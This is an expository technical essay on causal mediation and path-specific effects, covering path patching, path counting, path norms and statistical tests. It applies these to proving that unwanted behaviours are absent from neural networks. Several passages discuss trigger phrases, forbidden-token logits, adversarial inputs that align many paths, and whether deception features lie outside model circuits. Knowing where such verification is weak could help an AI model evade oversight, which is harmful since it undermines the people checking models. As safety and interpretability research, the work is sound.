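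Freedman (1987) argued in *As Others See Us* that the assumptions behind a path model are inputs to the analysis, not outputs. In one of his examples, the analysis wrongly finds no effect. Suppose $X$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and $Y = X^2$. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of zero, which suggests that changing $X$ does nothing to $Y$, although $X$ determines $Y$ completely.

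Freedman also questioned what a direct effect means. If $Z$ affects $X$ and both affect $Y$, the direct effect of $Z$ is supposed to be the change in $Y$ when someone increases $Z$ and keeps $X$ fixed. But in the model, increasing $Z$ changes $X$, so he called this hypothetical intervention self-contradictory.

*From Association to Causation via Regression* (Freedman, 1997) uses invented figures to distinguish selecting from intervening, which are easy to confuse. The rate of cervical cancer is 100 per 100,000 among all women, and 80 among women exposed to neither herpes nor chlamydia. If the two infections cause the cancer, eliminating them should lower the overall rate to 80. If they only tend to accompany another virus that causes it, the rate will stay near 100. Selecting uninfected women gives 80 in both cases, so no analysis of these figures can predict the result of eliminating the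 infections.

### Effects that no experiment can measure

There is a way to make sense of Freedman's direct effect, which is to change the cause along one route while the other route behaves as if nothing had changed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined effects in this way. Let $Y(x,m)$ be the outcome when the cause is $x$ and the mediator is $m$, and let $M(x)$ be the value that the mediator takes naturally when the cause is $x$. For a change from a reference value $x^*$ to $x$, the natural effects are

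$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*)), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*)).$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps its reference value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change in the outcome when the mediator changes but the cause keeps its reference value. In a hiring dispute, for example, the NDE of sex is how much male applicants' chances would change if employers treated their applications as though women with the same qualifications had sent them. Robins and Greenland used essentially the same idea of a direct effect in 1992.

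The term $Y(x, M(x^*))$ is the outcome for a treated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment, a situation that never occurs. Measuring it would require testing the same patients both with and without the treatment, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. Researchers can still estimate its average if they assume that certain variables are independent.

Even a perfect set of experiments cannot determine the effect of some longer paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that patients take for it. To remove only the antibiotics' part of AZT's effect, we have to suppose that antibiotic use is what it would have been without AZT, while survival still responds to the pneumonia that AZT caused.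 Pneumonia therefore needs two different values at once. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness.

Their proof uses two models that agree on every experiment. A treatment affects $R$, and $R$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $V$. There are three equally common kinds of people, with these values of $R$:

| Kind of person | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
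| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so a trial that treats some people and not others gives the same results for both. Now let $V$ copy $R$, and let $Y$ be 1 if either $V$ or $R$ is 1 and depend on a coin toss otherwise. To find the effect of the path through $V$ alone, we give $V$ the value $R$ would have with treatment, and give $Y$ directly the value $R$ would have without it.

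In model 2 this path changes nobody's outcome, because nobody's $R$ goes from 0 to 1. In model 1 the first kind of person goes from having $Y = 1$ with probability one half to always having $Y = 1$, which raises the average of $Y$ by one sixth. No experiment on these variables can distinguish the two models, so none can establish whether the path has an effect. This problem does not arise in linear models, where the effect of a path is the product of its coefficients.

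Statisticians still can't estimate some path effects without extra assumptions, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) restates. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) assumes that certain variables are independent across hypothetical worlds, which can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same person in two worlds at once.

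### Changing the definition

Another option is to define the effect differently. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a definition that can be estimated whether or not there is a recanting witness. A popular alternative, the randomised interventional effect, replaces each person's own mediator value with one drawn at random from the whole treated or untreated population.

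Miles showed in 2023 that such a measure can be nonzero when no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose treatment changes the mediator from 0 to 1 in half the population, but their outcome does not depend on the mediator. In the other half, the outcome equals the mediator, but the mediator is 0 with or without treatment. Nobody has an indirect effect, but if each person's mediator is drawn at random from the values in the treated population, people in the second half have a 50% chance of receiving a 1. The average outcome then rises from 0 to 0.25.

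The opposite error, measuring no effect where one exists, is worse for a claim of absence and just as easy to construct. Suppose treatment changes the mediator from 0 to 1 in half the population, whose outcome equals the mediator, and from 1 to 0 in the other half, whose outcome is 1 minus the mediator. Treatment then raises everyone's outcome from 0 to 1 through the mediator. But half the mediator values are 1 with or without treatment, so random draws of the mediator have the same distribution in both cases and the measured effect is zero.

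The same thing can happen in a language model if researchers replace a component's output with its output on a randomly chosen text. For example, a head might mark a trigger phrase with a high value in English and a low value in French, and later layers might use the value differently in each language. The head's outputs, pooled across both languages, would then show no difference between texts with the trigger and texts without it. Comparing each text with an altered version of itself avoids the problem.

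### Path patching

For a neural network, researchers can nearly always make that comparison. Niles's objection doesn't apply because the architecture supplies the diagram, and anyone with the weights can set any internal value or run the same text twice with one token changed. In the three-person example, this amounts to reading both of a person's values of $R$ from the table. A recanting witness is then not a problem, because a researcher can compute a component's output on two inputs and send each value along a different route.

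This procedure is called path patching. Wang and colleagues introduced it for their study of sentences with two names, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their method gives every path its own copy of the input. A residual network with two layers computes

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x,$$

in which $x$ occurs four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label produces

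$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test the path through both layers, we change only $x_3$. In the scalar network with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, changing $x_3$ from 1 to 3 raises the output by 2, from 4.5 to 6.5. The path's term in the expansion, $abx$, also rises by 2, from 1 to 3, so the two methods agree. For nonlinear layers, the expansion may have no separate term for the path, but the test still gives a value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that this value exactly equals the deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

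In their framework, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter, which implies that the other paths don't. To test it, they feed a reference input to the listed paths and a different input to the rest, and measure how much the output changes. They tried this on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web pages as test data.

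In the simplest account of these induction heads, the value and the query each depend only on the token at the relevant position, read directly from the stream, and the key depends only on the head that attends to the preceding token. Scores run from 0%, for the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter at all, to 100%, for an exact match on every example. The three parts of the account scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, and all three together scored only 28.2%, so the paths that the account leaves out clearly had an effect.

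Adding some of these paths, which run through first-layer heads at the same positions, raised the combined score to 48.6%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that requiring a zero difference on every input was too strict for modern networks, so they average the difference across inputs. They suggest using the maximum instead when rare failures matter.

What counts as a path depends on how the researcher draws the graph. When Wang and colleagues measure the effect of one head on another, they freeze the other attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute. Their direct effect therefore includes any influence that passes through an MLP layer. A researcher who treats each MLP layer as a separate node could correctly find no direct effect where Wang and colleagues find a large one.

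### No direct effect, no indirect effect, full total effect

Even with a fixed graph and exact measurements, the effects of separate paths may not account for the whole. Let

$$Y = X \cdot M, \qquad M = X,$$

and change $X$ from 0 to 1. The direct effect changes $X$ to 1 but keeps $M$ at 0, so $Y = 1 \cdot 0 = 0$, which is no change. The indirect effect changes $M$ to 1 but keeps $X$ at 0, so $Y = 0 \cdot 1 = 0$, again no change. But the total effect is 1, because both factors become 1 and so does their product. A researcher could test each of the two routes, correctly find no effect on either, and wrongly conclude that $X$ does not affect $Y$.

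Pearl describes a patient with this structure. The patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the comparison keeps the aspirin at zero, its level without treatment. If aspirin does nothing by itself, there is no natural indirect effect either, although the patient recovers when treated.

The total effect does equal a sum of path effects, but not the obvious one. To derive it, we add and subtract $Y(x^*, M(x))$:

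$$Y(x,M(x)) - Y(x^*,M(x^*)) = \big[Y(x^*,M(x)) - Y(x^*,M(x^*))\big] - \big[Y(x^*,M(x)) - Y(x,M(x))\big].$$

The first bracket is the indirect effect of moving from $x^*$ to $x$. The second is the direct effect of moving back, from $x$ to $x^*$, with the mediator at the value it has under $x$. This gives Pearl's formula:

$$\mathrm{TE}(x^* \to x) = \mathrm{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \mathrm{NDE}(x \to x^*).$$

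In the example, moving $X$ back from 1 to 0 while $M$ stays at 1 changes $Y$ from 1 to 0, so the reverse direct effect is $-1$. The total effect is $0 - (-1) = 1$, as it should be. In a linear system, the reverse effect is minus the forward effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

So the size of a path's effect depends on the reference input. For a change from $x^*$ to $x$ in this example, the direct and indirect effects both equal $x^*(x - x^*)$, while the total effect is $x^2 - x^{*2}$:

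| Change in $X$ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 to 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

With a reference of 0, both path effects are zero for every $x$, so testing more values of $x$ would not reveal an effect. With a reference of $-1$ and a comparison value of 1, the paths have large effects but the total effect is zero.

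The total effect exceeds the sum of the two path effects by $(x - x^*)^2$, an interaction that comes from changing both routes together. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland's pure effects exclude this interaction, while their total direct and total indirect effects include it. For the change from 0 to 1, pairing the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect gives 0 and 1, while pairing the total direct effect with the pure indirect effect gives 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to the total effect, so the interaction can be assigned to either path. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) states that this decomposition is not unique.

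The term "natural indirect effect" is also used inconsistently. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* uses it for Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, which is 1 in the example, while Pearl's definition gives 0. A report of "no natural indirect effect" could therefore be true or false of the same system, depending on which definition the reader uses.

With more paths, if we switch them one at a time from one input to the other, their effects always add up to the total effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* does this for four paths. But when paths interact, each path's effect depends on which others have already been switched, and four paths can be switched in 24 orders.

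Products of this kind are common in transformers, because an attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value and the same token can affect both. In the earlier example of frozen attention, patching the trigger token into only the path to the attention score raises the weight from 0.01 to about 0.80, but the OV entry stays at the ordinary token's 0, so the forbidden token's logit does not change. Patching the trigger into only the path to the value raises the OV entry to 10, but the weight stays at 0.01, so the logit rises by only 0.1. Patching both paths raises the logit by about 8.

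If we start from the trigger instead, restoring the ordinary token on either path alone lowers the logit by about 8, so each path appears to carry the whole effect. It is therefore worth testing a claim of absence in both directions. This would have revealed the effect in both of these examples, but it can still miss an effect in other cases. For example, if $Y = X(1-X)M$ and $M = X(1-X)$, changing $X$ between 0 and 1 has no effect on $Y$ in either direction along any path, but $Y$ is $1/16$ at $X = 0.5$.

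### Many circuits for one small network

Path effects have fixed values once we choose a graph and a pair of inputs, but the search for a circuit is much less constrained. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the possible explanations to be enumerated. Their main example uses two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

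They first ran every circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. This test is stricter than comparing outputs alone, but they still found 159 perfect matches after removing redundant ones, including some for each algorithm.

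The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 for the second, as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

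These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

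One possible reply is that an explanation needs only to be useful, which is a reasonable standard for many purposes. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues answered in 2024 that their method still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. But this standard is less help in showing that a behaviour is absent, because a circuit can predict the tested behaviour while leaving out a backup that would take over if the circuit were removed.

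### Claims that depend on the decomposition

The X·M example suggests a stronger test for individual paths. We can require that changing one copy of the input has no effect *whatever values the other copies have*, not just when they stay at a reference value. If every path passes this test, the output cannot depend on the input, since we could change the copies one by one without ever changing the output. The product $x_1x_2$ fails because changing $x_1$ changes the output when $x_2$ is 1. But the test requires us to cover all combinations of values, either by running them or by proving a bound.

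This removes the dependence on a reference input, but not the dependence on the graph. In the scalar network with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, all four paths have an effect, but the effects cancel. We could merge the two layers and their bypasses into a single multiplication by $(1+a)(1+b) = 0$. The merged network gives the same output as the original for every input, but none of its paths has an effect. Whether a path from $x$ has an effect therefore depends on how the network is written, even among versions that compute exactly the same function.

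A complete absence of paths is more informative than their presence. If any exact graph of the network has no path from an input to an output, the output is independent of that input, even if other graphs contain such a path. In a causal transformer, for example, no position receives information from a later one, so the output at each position is independent of later inputs.

A total effect is also the same for every exact decomposition, because it compares only the network's outputs. It still depends on which two inputs the researcher compares, as the zero effect of changing the input from $-1$ to 1 shows. The claim that $g(f(x)) < \tau$ for every $x$ in a domain depends on neither the decomposition nor a reference input, so a proof may use whichever exact decomposition makes the bound easiest to establish.

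By contrast, claims that a head has no direct effect, that a behaviour doesn't pass through a certain layer or that a neuron is outside the circuit are incomplete until someone specifies the graph, the inputs and the replacement values. The same is true of the claim, proposed in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a model's features for deception take no part in certain circuits. Two researchers could find different circuits that both reproduce the model's answers, only one of which includes a deception feature. The claim would then be true of only one circuit, although the model's probability of giving a deceptive answer would be the same whichever circuit was used to explain it.

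## Adding up exponentially many paths

A deep network has so many paths that their combined effect on an unwanted output may be large even if each path's effect is negligible. This can happen even after a researcher has fixed the graph, the inputs and the replacement values.

### Counting the paths

In a residual network, a path either passes through each block or bypasses it. Each block therefore doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. A network of 54 blocks has about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$.

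An attention layer offers more choices, because a path can take any one of its $H$ heads or bypass the layer. With $L$ layers there are $(1+H)^L$ paths. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, give the number that pass through exactly $l$ heads:

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $l$ layers, and $H^l$ counts the ways to choose one head in each. An attention-only transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. One is the direct path, 144 pass through one head, and 9,504 pass through two. About 94% pass through at least ten heads.

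Some papers count differently. *Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) counts $2^{kn}$ paths through $n$ blocks of $k$ parallel functions, because it lets each function be on or off separately. For the 12-layer transformer this would give $2^{144}$, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is the number of sets of heads that could be ablated. The expansion has far fewer terms, because no path goes through two heads of the same layer. For example, a layer with two heads contributes the factor $1 + f_1 + f_2$, which has three terms rather than four.

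### How small each path must be

A guarantee that $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ paths change a logit by less than 0.1 in total, whatever their signs, requires each path to contribute less than about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. If the contributions had equal size $\varepsilon$ and independent random signs, they would mostly cancel. The total of $N$ terms would typically be about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, so $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per path would be small enough.

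Ablating one path and comparing the outputs can't establish either figure in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers around 10 are about $10^{-6}$ apart.

A scalar version of the 12-layer model shows how small terms add up. In this version, every head multiplies its input by 0.01, and the model's input is 1.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Contribution of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
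| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 380,160 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.38 |
| 4 | 10,264,320 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.10 |
| 5 to 12 | about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ | at most $10^{-10}$ | 0.02 |

The output is $1.12^{12}$, or about 3.90. Discarding every path that contributes less than 0.001 would remove 1.46 of it, more than the direct path contributes.

Even three paths can add up to an output that none of them ranks first. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the direct path gives its largest boost to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score. A researcher who looked only at each path's top prediction would have missed the model's output.

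### Why the signs are not random

The random-sign threshold is about five million times more lenient than the worst-case one, but it assumes that the paths' signs are random. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues made a similar assumption in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) to study how networks train. They wrote a network's output as a sum over paths, then gave each path an independent random input and an independent chance of being active. They acknowledged that one input of a real network feeds many paths, and they called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) used only two of the seven assumptions in earlier work, but its theory for nonlinear networks still did not apply directly to practice.

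The main problem is that paths share factors. In the scalar model, 144 coefficients determine all $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ contributions. If the coefficients are all positive, so is every contribution, and reversing the sign of one head's coefficient reverses the sign of all $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ paths through that head. Heads in a real transformer are matrices, so contributions can vary in more ways, but even a model with billions of parameters has far more paths than parameters. Dherin and Munn give the same reason for calling the comparison between a residual network and an ensemble of separate models inexact.

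Very weak dependence is enough to spoil the estimate. If every pair of contributions has correlation $\rho$, the typical size of the total is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N\,(1+(N-1)\rho)}.$$

With $N = 13^{12}$ and a correlation of one in a million, this is about 4,800 times larger than for independent contributions.

There is also good reason to expect dependence. Training adjusts the weights so that paths jointly raise the logit of the correct token, and an attacker can search for a text on which many contributions to a forbidden token line up. (Bounds from randomly sampled paths don't need random signs, because the sampling supplies the randomness.)

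### Summing without listing

A network adds up its paths without computing each one separately. The scalar network multiplies its input by $1+a$ and then by $1+b$, without forming the four separate terms. Similarly, one forward pass of the 12-layer transformer evaluates 144 heads and so adds up all $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ contributions with their correct signs. But this sum is the model's output on one input, so it establishes no more than an ordinary test.

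A total for each path length is more informative. Elhage and colleagues needed one because no individual virtual head in their two-layer model seemed important, but the virtual heads could still have mattered together. To measure this, they reran the model with frozen attention. Each run adds the head outputs saved from the previous run, starting with zeros. This restores the paths that are one head longer, so the change in loss between consecutive runs measures the joint effect of all paths of that length.

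The scalar network with $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and an input of 1 takes three runs:

| Paths included | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 | Output | Saved for the next run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct path only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Up to one layer | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 and −3 |
| Up to two layers | 2 | −3 | 0 | |

In the second of these runs, layer 2 reads $1 + 2 = 3$ and computes $-3$, but the stream still receives the old value of $-1$. The difference of $-2$ is the contribution of the path through both layers. A 12-layer model needs only 13 such runs to separate the contributions of paths of each length.

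The virtual heads made so little difference in the two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues concentrated on the single-head terms, especially those of the second layer. They warned that virtual heads may matter more in larger models. Measuring the virtual heads' combined effect gives better evidence than checking each one separately.

The evidence still covers only average loss on the test text, with attention frozen. A small total for one path length can also hide large contributions that happen to cancel on that text.

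### The case for short paths

The best-known evidence that long paths matter little comes from image recognition. Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then deleted single blocks without retraining. Each deletion removed half of all paths, but accuracy barely changed unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without bypasses, reduced accuracy to chance.

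With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was still only around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. This leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper says a millionth, which seems to be a slip). Short paths are much more likely to survive. The fraction of paths through $x$ blocks that remains after deleting $d$ of $n$ is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

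For ten deletions, this is 34% at $x = 5$ but only 0.04% at $x = 27$, the most common length. The error also rose smoothly when the researchers swapped blocks, which creates paths that the network never used in training.

They next measured the gradient, which training uses to update the weights. For each path length, they sampled paths and sent the gradient back through the chosen blocks only, using the bypasses everywhere else. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks. They multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained on 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which favours such short paths, reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

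Even 0.45% of $2^{54}$ is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ paths, more than the 12-layer transformer has in total. The result is also about which paths drive learning on training images, so a long path with little influence on the gradient there could still contribute to the output on an unusual image.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set. They evaluated random samples of paths, with every path in a sample having the same length. Paths through a single head accounted for much of the models' predictive power, while longer paths predicted little better than chance.

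They also proved that, under certain limits on the weights and inputs, attention layers without bypasses or MLPs make the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector extremely quickly as depth increases. Such paths lose the information that distinguishes one position from another, but their output can still be large. For example, a long path that adds 5 to the logit of a forbidden token at every position would be useless for prediction but could still cause the model to produce that token.

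### Cutting the expansion short

If long paths contribute little in total, we can truncate the expansion by dropping them. In the table above, keeping paths through at most four heads leaves out only 0.02. This truncation works because the layers make small changes. If each head multiplied by $1/12$ instead of 0.01, the output would be $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, with the largest share coming from paths through six heads. The same truncation would lose more than 80% of the output.

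Dherin and Munn offer this growth as the reason deep residual networks have been hard to train without normalisation layers. Their expansion of a network with $n$ blocks has at least $\binom{n}{k}$ terms of order $k$, so the output can explode as $n$ increases. Multiplying each block's output by $\lambda = 1/n$ counteracts the growth by turning the sums into averages. This made it possible to train networks with thousands of layers without normalisation, but it reduced test accuracy. Setting $\lambda$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$ recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

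What a truncated expansion can guarantee depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose a network is linear and no block, before scaling, increases the size of its input. The terms of order $k$ then add up to at most $\binom{n}{k}\lambda^k$ times the size of the network's input. When $\lambda = 1/n$, this factor is at most $1/k!$, so all the terms beyond order five together add at most 0.0016 times the input's size, however deep the network is.

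With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and 54 blocks, the upper bound on the whole sum is nearly 1,000, compared with 2.7 for $\lambda = 1/n$. If the terms had random signs, their total would still be moderate, typically no more than $1/\sqrt{k!}$ at order $k$. So the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling, which gives better accuracy, keeps the output under control only if the paths partly cancel, and a worst-case argument can't assume they do. In nonlinear networks, the higher-order terms also involve derivatives of the blocks, which need their own bounds.

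### The path norm

There is a way to bound all the paths at once without truncating anything or assuming anything about their signs. It works most simply for ReLU networks, where a path runs from neuron to neuron and each neuron on it is either active or not. Without bias terms, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_p A_p(x)\,\Phi_p\,x_{s(p)}.$$

Here $\Phi_p$ is the product of the weights along path $p$, and $x_{s(p)}$ is the input value where the path starts. $A_p(x)$ is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Since $A_p(x)$ can never exceed 1,

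$$|f(x)| \le \max_i |x_i| \sum_p |\Phi_p|.$$

The sum on the right is the path norm. It depends only on the weights, so the inequality holds for every input. If the bound is below the threshold $\tau$ over the whole domain, it proves the universal claim. If the path norm is zero, every path contains a zero weight, which proves the structural claim that no route connects input to output.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path norm to networks with bypasses, biases and pooling. To compute it, we first replace every weight with its absolute value and every max-pooling unit, which passes on only its largest input, with a unit that adds up its inputs. We then run the network once on an input of ones. Nothing is negative, so every ReLU passes its input on unchanged and the output is the sum of $|\Phi_p|$ over all paths.

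The cost is that taking absolute values discards cancellation. In the scalar network with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the bypasses have weight 1 and the path norm is

$$(1+|2|)(1+|-1|) = 1+2+1+2 = 6.$$

For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the method therefore guarantees only that the output is at most 6, although the output is always 0. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, all the terms have the same sign, so the bound of 4.5 is exact.

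The path norm is still better than the more common approach of bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. Suppose one layer has a weight of 1,000 leading into neuron A, and the next layer has a weight of 1,000 leading out of neuron B. All other weights are 0. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a million, but no path connects the two weights, so the path norm is 0.

### What the path norm of a real network looks like

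Gonon and colleagues measured a path norm of $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. For versions with 34 to 152 layers, the calculation exceeded the limit of the 32-bit number format, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

The path norm was meant to limit how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Although this bound concerns only average performance, it is about 30 orders of magnitude too loose, because it is proportional to the norm and would be informative only if the norm were about 10 or less. The norm is equally uninformative as a limit on the output of ResNet-18, since it allows logits of around $10^{30}$.

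The same measurements show how much an assumption of random signs would lower the estimate. The square root of the sum of the *squared* path products was only 250 for ResNet-18. This would be the typical length of the whole output vector if every path were active with an independent random sign and the inputs all had size 1.

Gonon and colleagues give further reasons for the looseness. The bound allows for an input that activates every path at once, and it counts all nine inputs to a max-pooling unit although the unit passes on only one. Removing small weights helps, because setting a single weight to zero eliminates every path through it. After 19 rounds of pruning and retraining, the path norm of ResNet-18 had fallen by 13 orders of magnitude to about $10^{17}$, but it would have to fall by about 17 more to reach 1. The network was more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds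 and still far better than guessing after the last.

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) gives a related bound on the effect of deleting weights. Each weight's score is the total magnitude of the paths through it. Deleting a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores, times the largest input value or 1, whichever is greater. In the scalar network with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the first layer's score is $2 + 2 = 4$, although deleting it changes nothing. The second layer's score is $1 + 2 = 3$, which is exactly how much deleting it changes the output when the input is 1.

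This is the worst-case guarantee that the pruning experiments on average loss lacked, and computing it for all the weights of ResNet-18 takes 32 milliseconds. Pruning 10% to 80% of the weights by this score gave the same accuracy after retraining as the usual method of deleting the smallest weights. But accuracy after retraining is not evidence that the bound is tight. With a path norm of $10^{30}$, the deleted weights would have to carry less than about $10^{-31}$ of the total path magnitude to guarantee a change below 0.1.

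Neither paper covers attention, whose weights depend on the input. For an attention-only model without normalisation, a similar bound follows from the fact that each head takes a weighted average. Let $m_l$ hold the largest absolute value, over all positions, of each channel of the residual stream after layer $l$. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so

$$m_{l+1} \le \Big(I + \sum_h |W_{OV}^h|\Big)\,m_l,$$

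where the bars replace every matrix entry by its absolute value. This holds for every attention pattern, so it covers induction heads and any other influence through the QK circuits, which the higher-order ablation misses. If the coefficients in the 12-layer scalar model were a mixture of 0.01 and $-0.01$, the bound would still be 3.90 on every text. To get below that, a proof has to use some knowledge of which paths oppose each other or can never be active together, which is how an understanding of the model's mechanism can tighten a bound.

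## Statistical bounds on overlooked paths

The path norm and similar bounds hold for every input, but on real networks they are far too loose to rule anything out. Researchers can get much tighter bounds by running the network, but these hold only for a stated distribution of inputs and at a stated confidence level. They must also cover components that nobody examined individually, and the usual significance test is unsuitable for this.

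### Making a sizeable effect the null hypothesis

An ordinary significance test tests the null hypothesis that an effect is zero. A "not significant" result means only that the data did not rule out zero. Small or noisy experiments often produce this result even when the effect is real, so if it is read as "no effect", worse data make it easier to conclude that an effect is absent.

A test meant to show absence must use the null hypothesis that the effect is at least some size $\theta$. Data can then reject the null hypothesis only if they are inconsistent with an effect that large, so a poor experiment leaves the question open.

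Suppose that patching a head raises a forbidden token's logit by 0.1 on average over 25 prompts, with a standard error of 0.2. This is not significantly different from zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. If an effect of 0.3 would matter, the experiment hasn't shown that the effect is negligible, because a true effect of 0.3 would give an estimate of 0.1 or lower about 16% of the time.

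With 2,500 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.02. If the estimate is still 0.1, it is five standard errors above zero and ten below the threshold. The ordinary test correctly shows a significant effect, and the reversed test correctly shows that the effect is too small to matter. Turner, Wu and Batson's criterion for a practically zero virtual weight meets the same standard.

### Attribution patching and what it misses

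Activation patching measures a component's total effect by replacing its output on a clean prompt with its output on a reference prompt, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers. Each component needs its own run of the model. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each position counts separately, so patching them all is impractical.

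Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, studied a shortcut, attribution patching (AtP), which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{ref}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's output on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The researchers then patch the components with the largest estimates to check them. This catches false positives, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never checked.

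One cause of such misses is saturated attention. It also hides an induction head's dependence on the earlier token from gradient-based methods. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.999 on the clean prompt, and substituting the reference key lowers its score by 10. The weight falls to about 0.04, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.01. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the replacement key or query, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

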